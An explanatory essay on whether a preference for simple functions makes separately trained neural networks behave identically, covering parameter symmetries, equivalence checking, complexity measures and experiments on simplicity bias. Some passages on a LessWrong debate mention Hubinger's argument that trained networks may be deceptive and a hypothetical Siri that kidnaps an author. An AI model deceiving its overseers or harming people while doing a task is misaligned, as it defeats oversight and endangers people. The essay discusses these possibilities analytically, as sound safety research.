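# Must simple functions learned by neural networks be identical? Divergence on rare inputs and the limits of proving equivalence

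## Networks, functions and three kinds of sameness

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from examples, and people then use the network on new inputs. The examples almost never determine what the output should be for these, because a great many functions agree on all the examples but differ elsewhere. Training ends with one of these functions, and it tends to be a simple one. Some people infer that separately trained networks must be nearly identical, and others deny it. Much of the disagreement depends on what "simple" and "identical" mean.

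### What a network computes

The plainest networks are stacks of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z): it passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two outputs, and two hidden units in between:

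h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1)  
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)  
y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2  
y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2

For the input (1, 0), the sum inside h₁ is −1, so h₁ = 0. The sum inside h₂ is 2, so h₂ = 2, and the outputs are 0 and −2. Since ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces joined together.

The network's parameters are its weights and biases. This network has twelve, while large language models have billions. The parameter values determine the output for every possible input. The learned function is this complete map from inputs to outputs, including inputs absent from training. A network fits the data if it gives the required output on every training example.

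A training run starts from random parameter values, goes through the examples in a random order and adjusts the parameters a little at each step. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. In *PolyPythias* (2025), the seed determines both the starting parameters and the data order, and the project trained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for the starting parameters and the data order. Across five models of 300 million parameters in each condition, the standard deviation of the loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Either source alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. Two runs with the same loss can still have learned different functions,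 because the loss is only one summary number per run.

### Many parameter settings, one function

Two training runs with different seeds almost always end with different parameters, but they may still compute the same function. In *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes, "Parameter space is not function space". In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) define the parameter-function map, which takes each parameter setting to the function it computes and takes many settings to the same function.

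For example, swapping the two hidden units in the network above, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, because each output is a sum over the hidden units and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling a unit can also preserve the outputs. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h₂ by 10 makes the unit output ten times as much, because max(0, 10z) = 10 max(0, z). Dividing its outgoing weights by 10, from −1 and −2 to −0.1 and −0.2, cancels this change on every input. For the input (1, 0), h₂ is now 20 and the outputs are still 0 and −2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule as (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α) for any positive α, where w is a unit's incoming weights, b is its bias and a is its outgoing weights.

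A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings and d free scaling factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). For 64 units, d! is about 10⁸⁹. Units can be swapped whatever the activation function. Rescaling requires an activation like ReLU, whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input. It fails for S-shaped activations such as tanh, but there the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit can be flipped instead.

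One can also add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses both methods to build networks that differ internally but have identical outputs. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions swaps and sign flips account for all the redundancy. In ReLU networks, swaps and rescalings do not account for all of it, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For example, a single unit max(0, ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero everywhere whether b = 0 or b = −1, yet no swap or rescaling turns one setting into the other. Two ReLU networks may therefore compute the same function even if their parameters still differ after someone has undone every swap and rescaling.

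*Not all solutions are created equal* lists one further change, which, unlike the others, is only guaranteed to preserve the network's outputs on the training data. Suppose x₁ equals x₂ in every training input. Adding 1 to a first-layer unit's weight on x₁ and subtracting 1 from its weight on x₂ adds x₁ − x₂ to the unit's input. This is zero throughout the training data, so no training output changes. The paper classes the change as preserving the function, but the output can change on an input where x₁ and x₂ differ. Under the definition above, this is a real change to the learned function, although both versions fit the training data equally well.

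### Measuring complexity

A complexity measure is a rule that gives each function a number. For Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are bits, Mingard and colleagues use the number of two-place connectives, such as AND and OR, in the shortest formula that expresses the function. "Output bit 1" scores 0 and "bit 1 AND bit 2" scores 1. In practice, people use a short formula that may not be the shortest. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), for example, runs a standard minimisation routine and counts the operations in the resulting formula.

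Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is more general. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. No program can compute K in every case, so experiments use substitutes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) represents a Boolean function of n bits as the string of its 2ⁿ outputs and uses a compression algorithm to estimate how much regularity the string has. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects. This shift matters little for long strings, but a function of three bits is a string of only eight, and the constant can easily be larger than that, so K is not very informative for very small functions.

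A norm measures size. The usual one for networks is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. It is a property of a parameter setting rather than a function. For example, rescaling h₂ by 10 raised the sum of squares of that unit's parameters from 11 to 600.05 without changing the function. A function's complexity can instead be measured by the smallest norm among all the parameter settings that compute it.

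Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to pick, from the functions that fit the data, those that score low on some such measure. The lowest-scoring function may differ from one measure to another.

### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks f and g are exactly equivalent on a domain if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in it. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call this strict equivalence. Whether two networks are equivalent can depend on the domain. For example, two image classifiers could match on every picture with pixel values from 0 to 255 but differ on values outside that range, and that difference may not matter in practice.

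Exact equality is often stricter than necessary. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a domain if their outputs never differ by more than ε on any input in it. For networks with several outputs, the definition must also specify how to measure the difference, for example by the largest gap in any single output. One input with a gap larger than ε is enough to refute ε-equivalence, and *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) formally states the problem as a search for such an input. Unlike exact equivalence, ε-equivalence is not transitive. If three networks output the constants 0, 0.08 and 0.16, and ε is 0.1, the second network is ε-equivalent to both of the others, but the first and third are not ε-equivalent because their outputs differ by 0.16.

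Two classifiers can choose different labels even when their scores are nearly identical. For example, if one network gives two classes the scores 0.501 and 0.499 and another gives them 0.499 and 0.501, each score differs by only 0.002. Eleftheriadis and colleagues therefore also define a version of equivalence for classifiers that requires only the same top label on every input.

The disagreement rate is the probability that two networks give different outputs on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For a classifier, the output is the label. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls this rate churn and shows that it cannot exceed the sum of the two networks' error rates, because the networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 1% of inputs therefore disagree on at most 2%. Their accuracy sets only this upper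 limit, since their disagreement rate would be zero if they made the same mistakes.

A low disagreement rate implies neither exact equivalence nor ε-equivalence. Let f output 0 on every number between 0 and 1. Let g do the same except near 0.3, where three extra ReLU units produce a triangular spike:

g(x) = 10⁶ [max(0, x − 0.3) − 2 max(0, x − 0.3 − 10⁻⁶) + max(0, x − 0.3 − 2·10⁻⁶)]

The spike is two millionths wide and reaches a height of 1. On inputs drawn evenly from the interval, f and g disagree with probability 0.000002, so a test on ten thousand random inputs would most likely find no difference. Yet they are neither exactly equivalent nor ε-equivalent for any ε below 1. Multiplying the factor in front by a thousand raises the gap to 1000 without changing the disagreement rate. The spike does require three units in g that f doesn't need, so a preference for simplicity would favor f.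 Two functions can differ even when their disagreement rate is exactly zero, if the distribution gives some inputs no probability. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) caution against reading too much into high similarity on one given set of inputs.

### Two equally simple functions of three bits

A case with only eight possible inputs shows how simplicity and sameness come apart. There are 2⁸ = 256 Boolean functions of three bits, and Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, points out that each new labelled input rules out exactly half of those still standing. Let the training data hold the four inputs in which bit 1 equals bit 2, each labelled with that shared value. The count of functions that fit drops from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and finally 16, one for each way of filling in the four missing answers.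 Four of the sixteen look like this:

| Input | Training label | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 1 AND bit 2 | Bit 1 OR bit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | unseen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | unseen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | unseen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | unseen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Measured by formula length, the simplest functions are "output bit 1" and "output bit 2", which need no connective. AND and OR need one. The other twelve, including the majority vote, depend on all three bits and so need at least two. A learner that always picks a simplest function that fits the data will therefore discard fourteen of the sixteen. This is a strong preference for simplicity, but it leaves a tie between two functions that disagree on every input the data did not cover.

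A network can realise either one with a single hidden ReLU unit. Weights of (1, 0, 0) on the three bits compute bit 1, and weights of (0, 1, 0) compute bit 2. To get from one to the other, subtract 1 from the first weight and add 1 to the second, which is the very kind of change that training data with x₁ = x₂ cannot detect. The two settings have the same norm as well. (The tie does depend on the measure. If outputs may lie between 0 and 1, the average of the two bits also fits the data, and weights of (½, ½, 0) have a smaller norm than either.)

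How often the two functions disagree depends on which inputs are used and how they are weighted. The disagreement rate is 0 on the training inputs and one half on all eight inputs weighted equally. If bits 1 and 2 differ only once in a thousand draws, the rate is 0.001, and someone testing the two networks on such draws could easily conclude that they are the same. Under any of these weightings, the functions are neither exactly equivalent on the eight inputs nor ε-equivalent for any ε below 1.

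Simplicity is a property of a single function, so one can compute the score of "output bit 1" without considering "output bit 2". Homogeneity is the degree to which separate training runs produce the same learned function, so assessing it requires at least two runs. If some runs learned to output bit 1 and others bit 2, each run would have found a simplest function, but the collection would not be homogeneous.

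Ties of this kind also occur with more than three bits. Mingard and colleagues gave random weights to a perceptron (a single-unit network) with seven input bits. Among the functions that output 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 inputs, the seven most probable each copied one input bit. Any two of those seven disagree on half of all inputs. The networks were untrained, so the result concerns which functions random weights tend to produce and doesn't show what training would do with data that fit one bit better than another.

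The competing rules also don't have to be mirror images. *Is Learning Feasible?* (Chan, 2020) labels six of the eight three-bit inputs, which leaves four possible functions. Two of them are "exactly one 1" and "an odd number of 1s", which agree on the unseen input 110 but differ on 111. More data or a narrower class of functions can remove such a choice. Nilsson gives an example in which six labelled inputs leave only one candidate if the learner considers only functions whose 1s and 0s can be separated by a plane. The same restriction would not be enough with the four inputs in the table, because a plane can separate the 1s from the 0s for all four functions shown there.

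Homogeneity can also occur without simplicity. A deterministic training procedure run with the same seed and everything else held fixed returns the same function each time, however complicated or inaccurate that function is.

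## The argument that a preference for simplicity makes trained networks alike

A dispute over whether a preference for simplicity makes trained networks alike began in the comments on a book announcement. In May 2025, Nate Soares, who posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res, announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (So8res, 2025) describes the book as concise and written for a broad audience. One commenter, Zack M. Davis, doubted that the book's argument would convince people who know how networks learn.

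The book's fourth chapter compares training with natural selection. As the essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises it, evolution optimised people purely for reproductive fitness, yet they are happy to use condoms. Training an AI towards a goal might likewise produce an AI with a different goal. The essay objects that training is closer to selective breeding, because developers choose what the network learns from. Davis raised the same objection in the comments, and Duncan Sabien, a MIRI staff member who endorses the book's position, answered it.

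### Many shapes that pass one test

Sabien answered with a drawing in which teal lines stand for the tests an AI must pass and a black shape stands for the AI its developers hope to grow inside them. Several other black shapes fit the lines just as well but bulge and branch differently where there are no lines. On this view, only the tests constrain the AI, and any particular goal the developers hope for is a small target in a very large space.

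Sabien anticipated the objection that training would pick the simplest shape, and responded with an analogy to tigers. A tiger's prey can barely tell orange from green, so natural selection did not remove a color that is conspicuous to humans. Developers' tests may have similar blind spots. The candidate shapes could all have the same simple outline on the page but differ in a third dimension that no test measures.

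Davis objected that the drawing treats simple and complicated shapes as equally likely. A network can represent a vast number of functions that fit the data and behave strangely elsewhere, but many more parameter settings compute simple functions, so training tends to find those. It might then be harmless that many parameter settings pass the tests, if they all compute similar functions.

Counting functions alone is misleading because the same function can be implemented in many ways. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a puzzle in which the data points lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while countless others pass through the same points and deviate from the line between them, so deviation looks almost certain. But the line has many implementations, because one can take the shortest program for it and add any amount of code that does nothing.

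Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for the line takes 20 bits, the shortest program for a certain wandering curve takes 30, and the computer ignores any bits after the end of a program. Of all 100-bit programs, 2⁸⁰ then compute the line and 2⁷⁰ compute the curve, so a program picked at random is 1,024 times as likely to compute the line as the curve.

### "Regular" or "chaotic"

Davis also argued, more broadly, that deep learning has proved far more regular than people had reason to expect in 2006. In a "regular" world, the architecture and the data determine the resulting AI according to principles that people can learn in advance, whereas in a "chaotic" world, outcomes vary wildly with the exact path that training takes. Davis read the book as assuming a chaotic world, because the book suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might come out differently on a second attempt.

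Two findings supported this argument. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that continuous paths of low loss connect the results of different training runs, so these results are not isolated minima. Moschella and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks trained on different data can learn internal representations so similar that one network can use another's without extra training.

These results are evidence against the idea that separate runs reach unrelated solutions, but they don't establish that the runs learn the same function. In the three-bit example above, a straight path of weights (1 − t, t, 0), with t running from 0 to 1, leads from the unit that computes bit 1 to the unit that computes bit 2. Every setting on the path gives exactly the required outputs on the training data, so the loss is zero all the way along, yet the two ends are different functions. Shared representations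 don't establish that the functions are the same either, since two networks could both represent bits 1 and 2 internally and output different ones.

Davis also pointed out that developers customise language models by having another model rate their answers and then reinforcing the highly rated ones. It is hard to see how this could work if the results of training were really unpredictable. Its success is good evidence of regularity on common requests, but much weaker evidence about rare ones, since a failure there would seldom show up.

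### The reply, and a request for a story

MIRI's Joe Rogero accepted that training favors simple functions but replied that many different simple functions could still fit the data. This is the earlier claim about AIs, applied to simple functions. He added that a shape that looks weird to people might still be simple in a way they had not noticed.

Davis answered that an argument can be bad even if its conclusion is true. "All squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles" has true premises and a true conclusion but is invalid. Davis objected to the step from "many AIs would pass" to "who knows which we will get", but allowed that a more careful counting argument might succeed. The two positions are compatible, because a simplicity bias can make most of the strange functions very unlikely and still leave several simple ones.

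A 2022 example from David Holmes helps to separate these effects. Holmes imagines a future version of the voice assistant Siri as a function from word sequences to actions. Its training data pair requests with good actions, but "tell me a story" is not among the requests. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both fit every training example but produce different actions for this request. With θ₁, Siri copies a story from the internet, while with θ₂ it kidnaps an author. Holmes predicts that training will strongly favor θ₁, because instructions for copying a story take far fewer characters than instructions for a kidnapping.

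Holmes concedes that the prediction is hard to make precise. The request has the same length whichever action follows, so the complexity must lie in how Siri interprets it, and measuring that complexity depends on the choice of language. If that language is the one Siri parses, the argument is circular. Holmes thinks this could be solved, perhaps by measuring the instructions Siri would have to send to its kidnapping drones.

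Even if the prediction is right and rules out θ₂, θ₁ is not the only setting left. A third setting might make Siri compose a new story, and a fourth might make it read out the first story in its library. The example gives no reason to think that copying a story from the internet is simpler than reading one from a library. Ten training runs could therefore produce networks that all avoid kidnapping anyone but still respond to the same request in several different ways.

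### The argument as four premises

The inference from simplicity to sameness needs more than a bias towards simple functions. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Training favors simple functions.
2. It favors them so strongly that each run ends at or near the simplest function that fits the data.
3. All the near-simplest functions that fit the data are the same.
4. This sameness extends to the rare inputs that matter.

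Therefore, separate training runs produce networks that behave alike on the rare inputs that matter.

Davis asserted only part of this argument. In the comments, Davis defended a bias towards simple functions and reported signs of regularity, but used an explicit "if" when suggesting that many parameter settings might be harmless. Someone would need the full argument to conclude from Davis's evidence that retraining a network yields essentially the same network.

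A strong bias toward simplicity does not by itself bring runs close to the simplest function, because complicated functions that are each improbable can be numerous enough to be probable together. In the example of the line and the wandering curves, if there are 1,024 curves of 30 bits each, then together they have as many programs as the line. Someone who draws a program at random from this group gets the line only half the time. Two independent draws compute the same function only about a quarter of the time, even though the line is a thousand times as likely as any single curve. Whether real training is more concentrated than this has to be tested by experiment.

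A strict definition of "near" makes it harder to show that every run ends near the simplest function, while a looser one covers more functions, which makes it harder to show that they are all the same. In the three-bit example, two functions fit even the strictest definition, and four fit if one connective is allowed. Adding a short exception clause to the simplest function can also produce a slightly longer one that differs from it on a single rare input.

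The argument covers rare inputs only if "the same" means that the near-simplest functions are exactly equivalent on a domain that includes those inputs. If it means only that their disagreement rate is low, agreement on rare inputs is a separate claim. Most of the evidence that networks agree comes from comparing them on samples of inputs, which supports only a low disagreement rate.

Sabien's analogy of a third dimension concerns this last step. A simplicity bias also applies in directions that no test covers, so Sabien cannot assume that the hidden parts of the shape are irregular. But a ball, a cylinder and a cone are all simple solids with circular cross-sections. Someone who saw only the circle could reasonably rule out a jagged solid and still not know which of these three it belonged to.

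### Path dependence

Hubinger (evhub on LessWrong) uses the term path dependence for how much the details of a training run affect its result. Path dependence is high if a network's behavior on new inputs depends strongly on the route that training took, and low if training ends with much the same network whatever the route. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) considers both cases because they call for different kinds of prediction. If path dependence is high, one has to ask which changes come early and which are easy to make from there, whereas if it is low, one can ignore the route and ask which final network the biases of training favor.

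In answer to a question, Hubinger explained that the comparison is between networks that reach the same training performance. The open question is how much one must know about the path training took to understand how they generalise, that is, how they behave on inputs outside the training data. This is very close to the question of homogeneity, because if only the seed changes, low path dependence means that the runs learn nearly the same function.

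A preference for simplicity doesn't determine whether a training procedure is path-dependent. On the three-bit data, the seed might determine whether one procedure learns bit 1 or bit 2, while another procedure always learns the lower-numbered bit. Both have the same preference for short formulas, but only the first is path-dependent. They differ in how they break ties, and a complexity measure that scores the two functions equally cannot supply a tie-breaking rule.

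Low path dependence also does not imply that simplicity alone decides the outcome. Hubinger assumes a mixture of two biases in that case, one towards functions that are simple to specify and one towards functions that are fast to compute. The two can favor different networks, because a short program may take a long time to run. All the runs might then agree on a function that is neither the simplest nor the fastest, because it scores best on the combination.

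### Equal training performance, different generalisation

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also observe, in *You Are What You Eat*, that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They use the established term underspecification for when the training distribution does not single out one solution. In this position paper, they argue that testing a network's behavior is not enough to make widely used AI systems safe. They say researchers also need to understand how patterns in the data shape the algorithm inside a network, and how that algorithm determines what the network does in new situations.

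The paper compares AI development with industrial chemistry. In both fields, engineers control the ingredients and the conditions. AI developers can predict a model's test loss fairly well from its size, data and computing power, but they cannot predict its exact properties in the same way. This qualifies Davis's picture of a regular world, because the loss can be regular even when the learned function is not.

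Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also explain how a preference for simplicity might work mathematically. They draw on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings do the same job. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning. Instead of following one training run, a Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability and updates it as data arrive. For a region U of parameter settings around a solution u, the total weight Z(U) after n examples satisfies, under certain technical conditions,

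−log Z(U) ≈ n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · log n.

Here ℓ(u) is the loss at u, and λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A solution in a broad, flat basin, where many nearby settings work about equally well, has a low λ. For a second solution v in a region V, subtracting one formula from the other gives the log-odds that the learner favors U over V:

log [Z(U) / Z(V)] ≈ n · [ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] · log n.

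Suppose, for illustration, that u is simpler but slightly less accurate, with a loss 0.01 higher and a λ 50 lower. After 10,000 examples, accuracy contributes −100 to the log-odds and simplicity about +460, so the learner overwhelmingly favors the simpler solution. After 100,000 examples, the contributions are −1,000 and about +576, so it favors the more accurate one. The preference changes, at about 54,500 examples, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n while the reward for simplicity grows only with its logarithm.

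The formula also shows the tie problem. If two solutions have equal loss and equal λ, both terms vanish, whatever the solutions do on inputs outside the training distribution. Even a strong preference for simplicity in this sense then cannot decide between them, and any preference must come from smaller terms that the approximation leaves out.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training does not necessarily find the settings a Bayesian learner would consider most probable. To connect the two, they adopt the hypothesis that training at a given step behaves like a Bayesian learner that has seen some number of examples, and that this number grows during training. If so, training could favor the simpler, less accurate solution for a while before moving to the other.

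### A shared function need not be the intended one

Even if all four premises hold and every run learns the same function, that function may not be the one the developers wanted. Suppose the developers in the three-bit example want "bit 1 AND bit 2" but use the procedure that always returns bit 1. Every run fits the data and learns the same function, but that function is wrong on 100 and 101, where AND gives 0. Training more copies and checking that they agree would never reveal the error.

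The singular learning theory example has the same structure. At 10,000 examples, nearly all the probability lies around the simpler solution, so repeated draws from the Bayesian learner would mostly resemble each other. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use such a case to warn that the simpler solution may be misaligned, meaning that it does not do what people intended, while the intended solution is more complex. In that case, a stronger preference for simplicity would make the learner produce the misaligned solution more consistently.

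Hubinger's analysis raises a similar worry. In the low path-dependence case, where separate runs produce much the same network, he still expects that network to be deceptive. His reason, which is disputed, is that deceptive goals are simpler to specify.

Image classifiers offer a less speculative case. People can usually find small changes to a picture that make a classifier give an answer no human would. Davis cited 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues that traced many of these errors to features that help predict the labels but make little sense to people. Different networks can all learn such features from the same pictures, and so share a reliance on a regularity in the data that their designers never meant them to use.

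If one copy of Siri reads a story from its library and another composes a new one, the two have learned different functions, but the person who asked may be happy with either. The variety among the shapes in Sabien's drawing therefore does not show that any of them is dangerous, just as agreement among them would not show that they are safe. The two sides in the comments were close on this point. Rogero asked why the simplest functions that fit the data should be conveniently safe, and Davis had already written that whether the simplest function is misaligned is exactly what needs explaining.

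## How strongly training favours simple functions

The argument's first premise is that training favours simple functions, and its second is that each run therefore ends at or near the simplest function that fits the data. Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from untrained networks. If networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, a search that starts from random parameters and stops once it fits the data is likely to end at a simple function.

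### Counting the functions that random parameters compute

The parameter-function map sends far more parameter settings to some functions than to others. To measure this imbalance, researchers repeatedly draw parameters at random and record which function the network computes. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reports an experiment that drew random parameters ten billion times for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions, almost all of which the network can express. Some functions came up repeatedly, and their frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as can be measured with a sample of that size. If all functions were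 equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. Changing the distribution of the random parameters had very little effect, and every high-probability function had low complexity.

The paper explains this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability. The bound applies to maps that are short to describe, nonlinear and highly redundant, and that do not mainly produce random-looking outputs. Networks qualify because "fill in the weights and evaluate every input" is a short description of the map, whereas a typical Boolean function has no description much shorter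 than its full list of outputs.

The bound only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so any probable function must be simple, but simple functions can also be improbable. It describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that any particular map is biased, so the evidence that neural networks favour simple functions comes from the sampling.

### What stands in for Kolmogorov complexity

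The usual approximate measure of a function's complexity is based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits the function's string of outputs into "words", starting a new word when it can no longer copy from earlier in the string. For 128-bit strings, the complexity is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The two constant functions have a complexity of 7 by definition.

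Two small cases worked by hand show a weakness of this measure, which is that the score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. With the inputs in numerical order, "output bit 1" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which makes three words and a score of 21. "Output bit 4" alternates between eight zeros and eight ones, which makes four words and a score of 28. The two functions differ only in which input they copy. The paper includes the caveat that the order of the list is not a feature of the function. It also reports that other measures, including the length of a short Boolean formula, correlated with probability, though they differed in which regularities they captured.

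The experiments therefore show a preference for functions that score low on several computable measures. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study, points out that any actual predictor must correspond to some computable description length rather than to K itself. Even these measures are hard to apply to larger networks. According to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), measures based on description length are difficult to compute for neural functions, and proofs that training finds a particular kind of solution, such as one with minimum norm, mostly cover restricted cases.

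### A strong preference can still leave the weight spread out

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* found a nearly flat distribution over complexity in 100 million draws from a ten-layer network on the seven-bit problem. A random network was therefore about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity, although each individual simple function was vastly more likely than each complex one.

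The ranking of functions by probability shows how little weight the top one can hold. The 2018 experiment found that the function of rank r had a probability close to 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), a pattern known as Zipf's law, with no constants to adjust. The researchers could observe only the upper end of the ranking, but suppose the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions. Since ln 2¹²⁸ is about 88.7, the most probable function gets 1/88.7, or about 1.1%. Adding up the terms gives these totals:

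| Most probable functions included | Share of total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% |
| 1 million | 16% |
| 10¹⁹ | 50% |

The top function is about 10³⁸ times as likely as the least likely one, yet 99% of random networks compute a function other than the top one. Two networks drawn independently would compute the same function only about once in 4,800 tries.

The exponent α determines how concentrated probability is on a few functions. If each function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), all functions of that complexity together have probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 are together 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 50. With α = 1.2, the ratio is reversed, and random networks would mostly compute very simple functions. The measured networks lie near α = 1, and the researchers could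 not make the bias much stronger.

They weakened the bias towards simple functions in networks with tanh activations by increasing σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8. This pushes the network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nearly all random networks computed complicated functions. In ReLU networks, changing the spread of the weights made hardly any difference.

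The researchers trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 1 did much better than those with σ_w = 8, which have a weaker bias towards simple functions. Both did badly on very complex targets. This is good evidence for the first premise, because changing the strength of the bias changed what the trained networks learned.

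The same experiment counts against the strict form of the second premise. Different starting points led to many different functions, all of which fit the 64 examples. The most common function was typically simpler than the target with σ_w = 1 and more complex with σ_w = 8.

### What training data change

Training data rule out every function that gets a training example wrong. In the Bayesian picture, the remaining functions keep their prior probabilities, scaled up to add to 1. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits all m randomly drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for a function that is wrong on half the inputs and 0.0055 for one that is wrong on 10 of the 128 inputs. For a function that is wrong on a single input, it is 0.61, or exactly one half if no example repeats.

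Suppose the target ranks 1,000th under the Zipf prior, which gives it a prior probability of about 0.001%. Functions unrelated to the target match each label about half the time, so after 20 examples they retain about a millionth of their weight. The target then outweighs all of them together by about 12 to 1, and after 64 examples by about 200 trillion to 1.

The data do much less to rule out the remaining competitors, which are the functions that resemble the target. One example is the rule "the target, except on this one unseen input". Naming one of 128 inputs takes 7 bits, so under a prior of 2^(−K) each such rule has at most about 1/128 of the target's weight. But there are 64 unseen inputs, so together these rules could have up to half the target's weight. If it takes another five bits to express that there is an exception, the total falls to 1/64 of the target's weight. Increasing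 the number of inputs does not make this total vanish, because the number of possible exceptions grows as fast as the weight of each one shrinks. The calculation assumes that the prior follows 2^(−K) down to single exceptions, which no experiment on realistic networks has shown. If it does, the data can make it almost certain that the learned function nearly matches the target, while leaving it uncertain whether the two match exactly.

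### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

The calculations so far treat a trained network as a random network that happens to fit the data, but real training adjusts the parameters step by step, usually through stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how much this changes the functions that networks learn. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 handwritten examples from the MNIST collection. They did this a million times and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. For comparison, they conditioned a Gaussian process on the same training data and drew a million samples from it. This Gaussian process is a statistical model that matches the random network exactly if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

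There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label 100 images in two classes. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the training runs and 90% of the Bayesian samples. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. Their average error rates were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Other training algorithms and data sets gave broadly similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main source of the bias is the parameter-function map rather than SGD.

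A "function" here is only a labelling of 100 images drawn from the same collection as the training data, so this result supports the second premise less strongly than it appears to. The researchers used so few images because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. They also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so probabilities multiply as the test set grows. For example, if the most common labelling of 100 images had a probability of 20%, the most common labelling of 1,000 images would have a probability of about one in ten million. The apparent concentration on a few functions therefore depends on the small test set, and the experiment did not examine unusual images.

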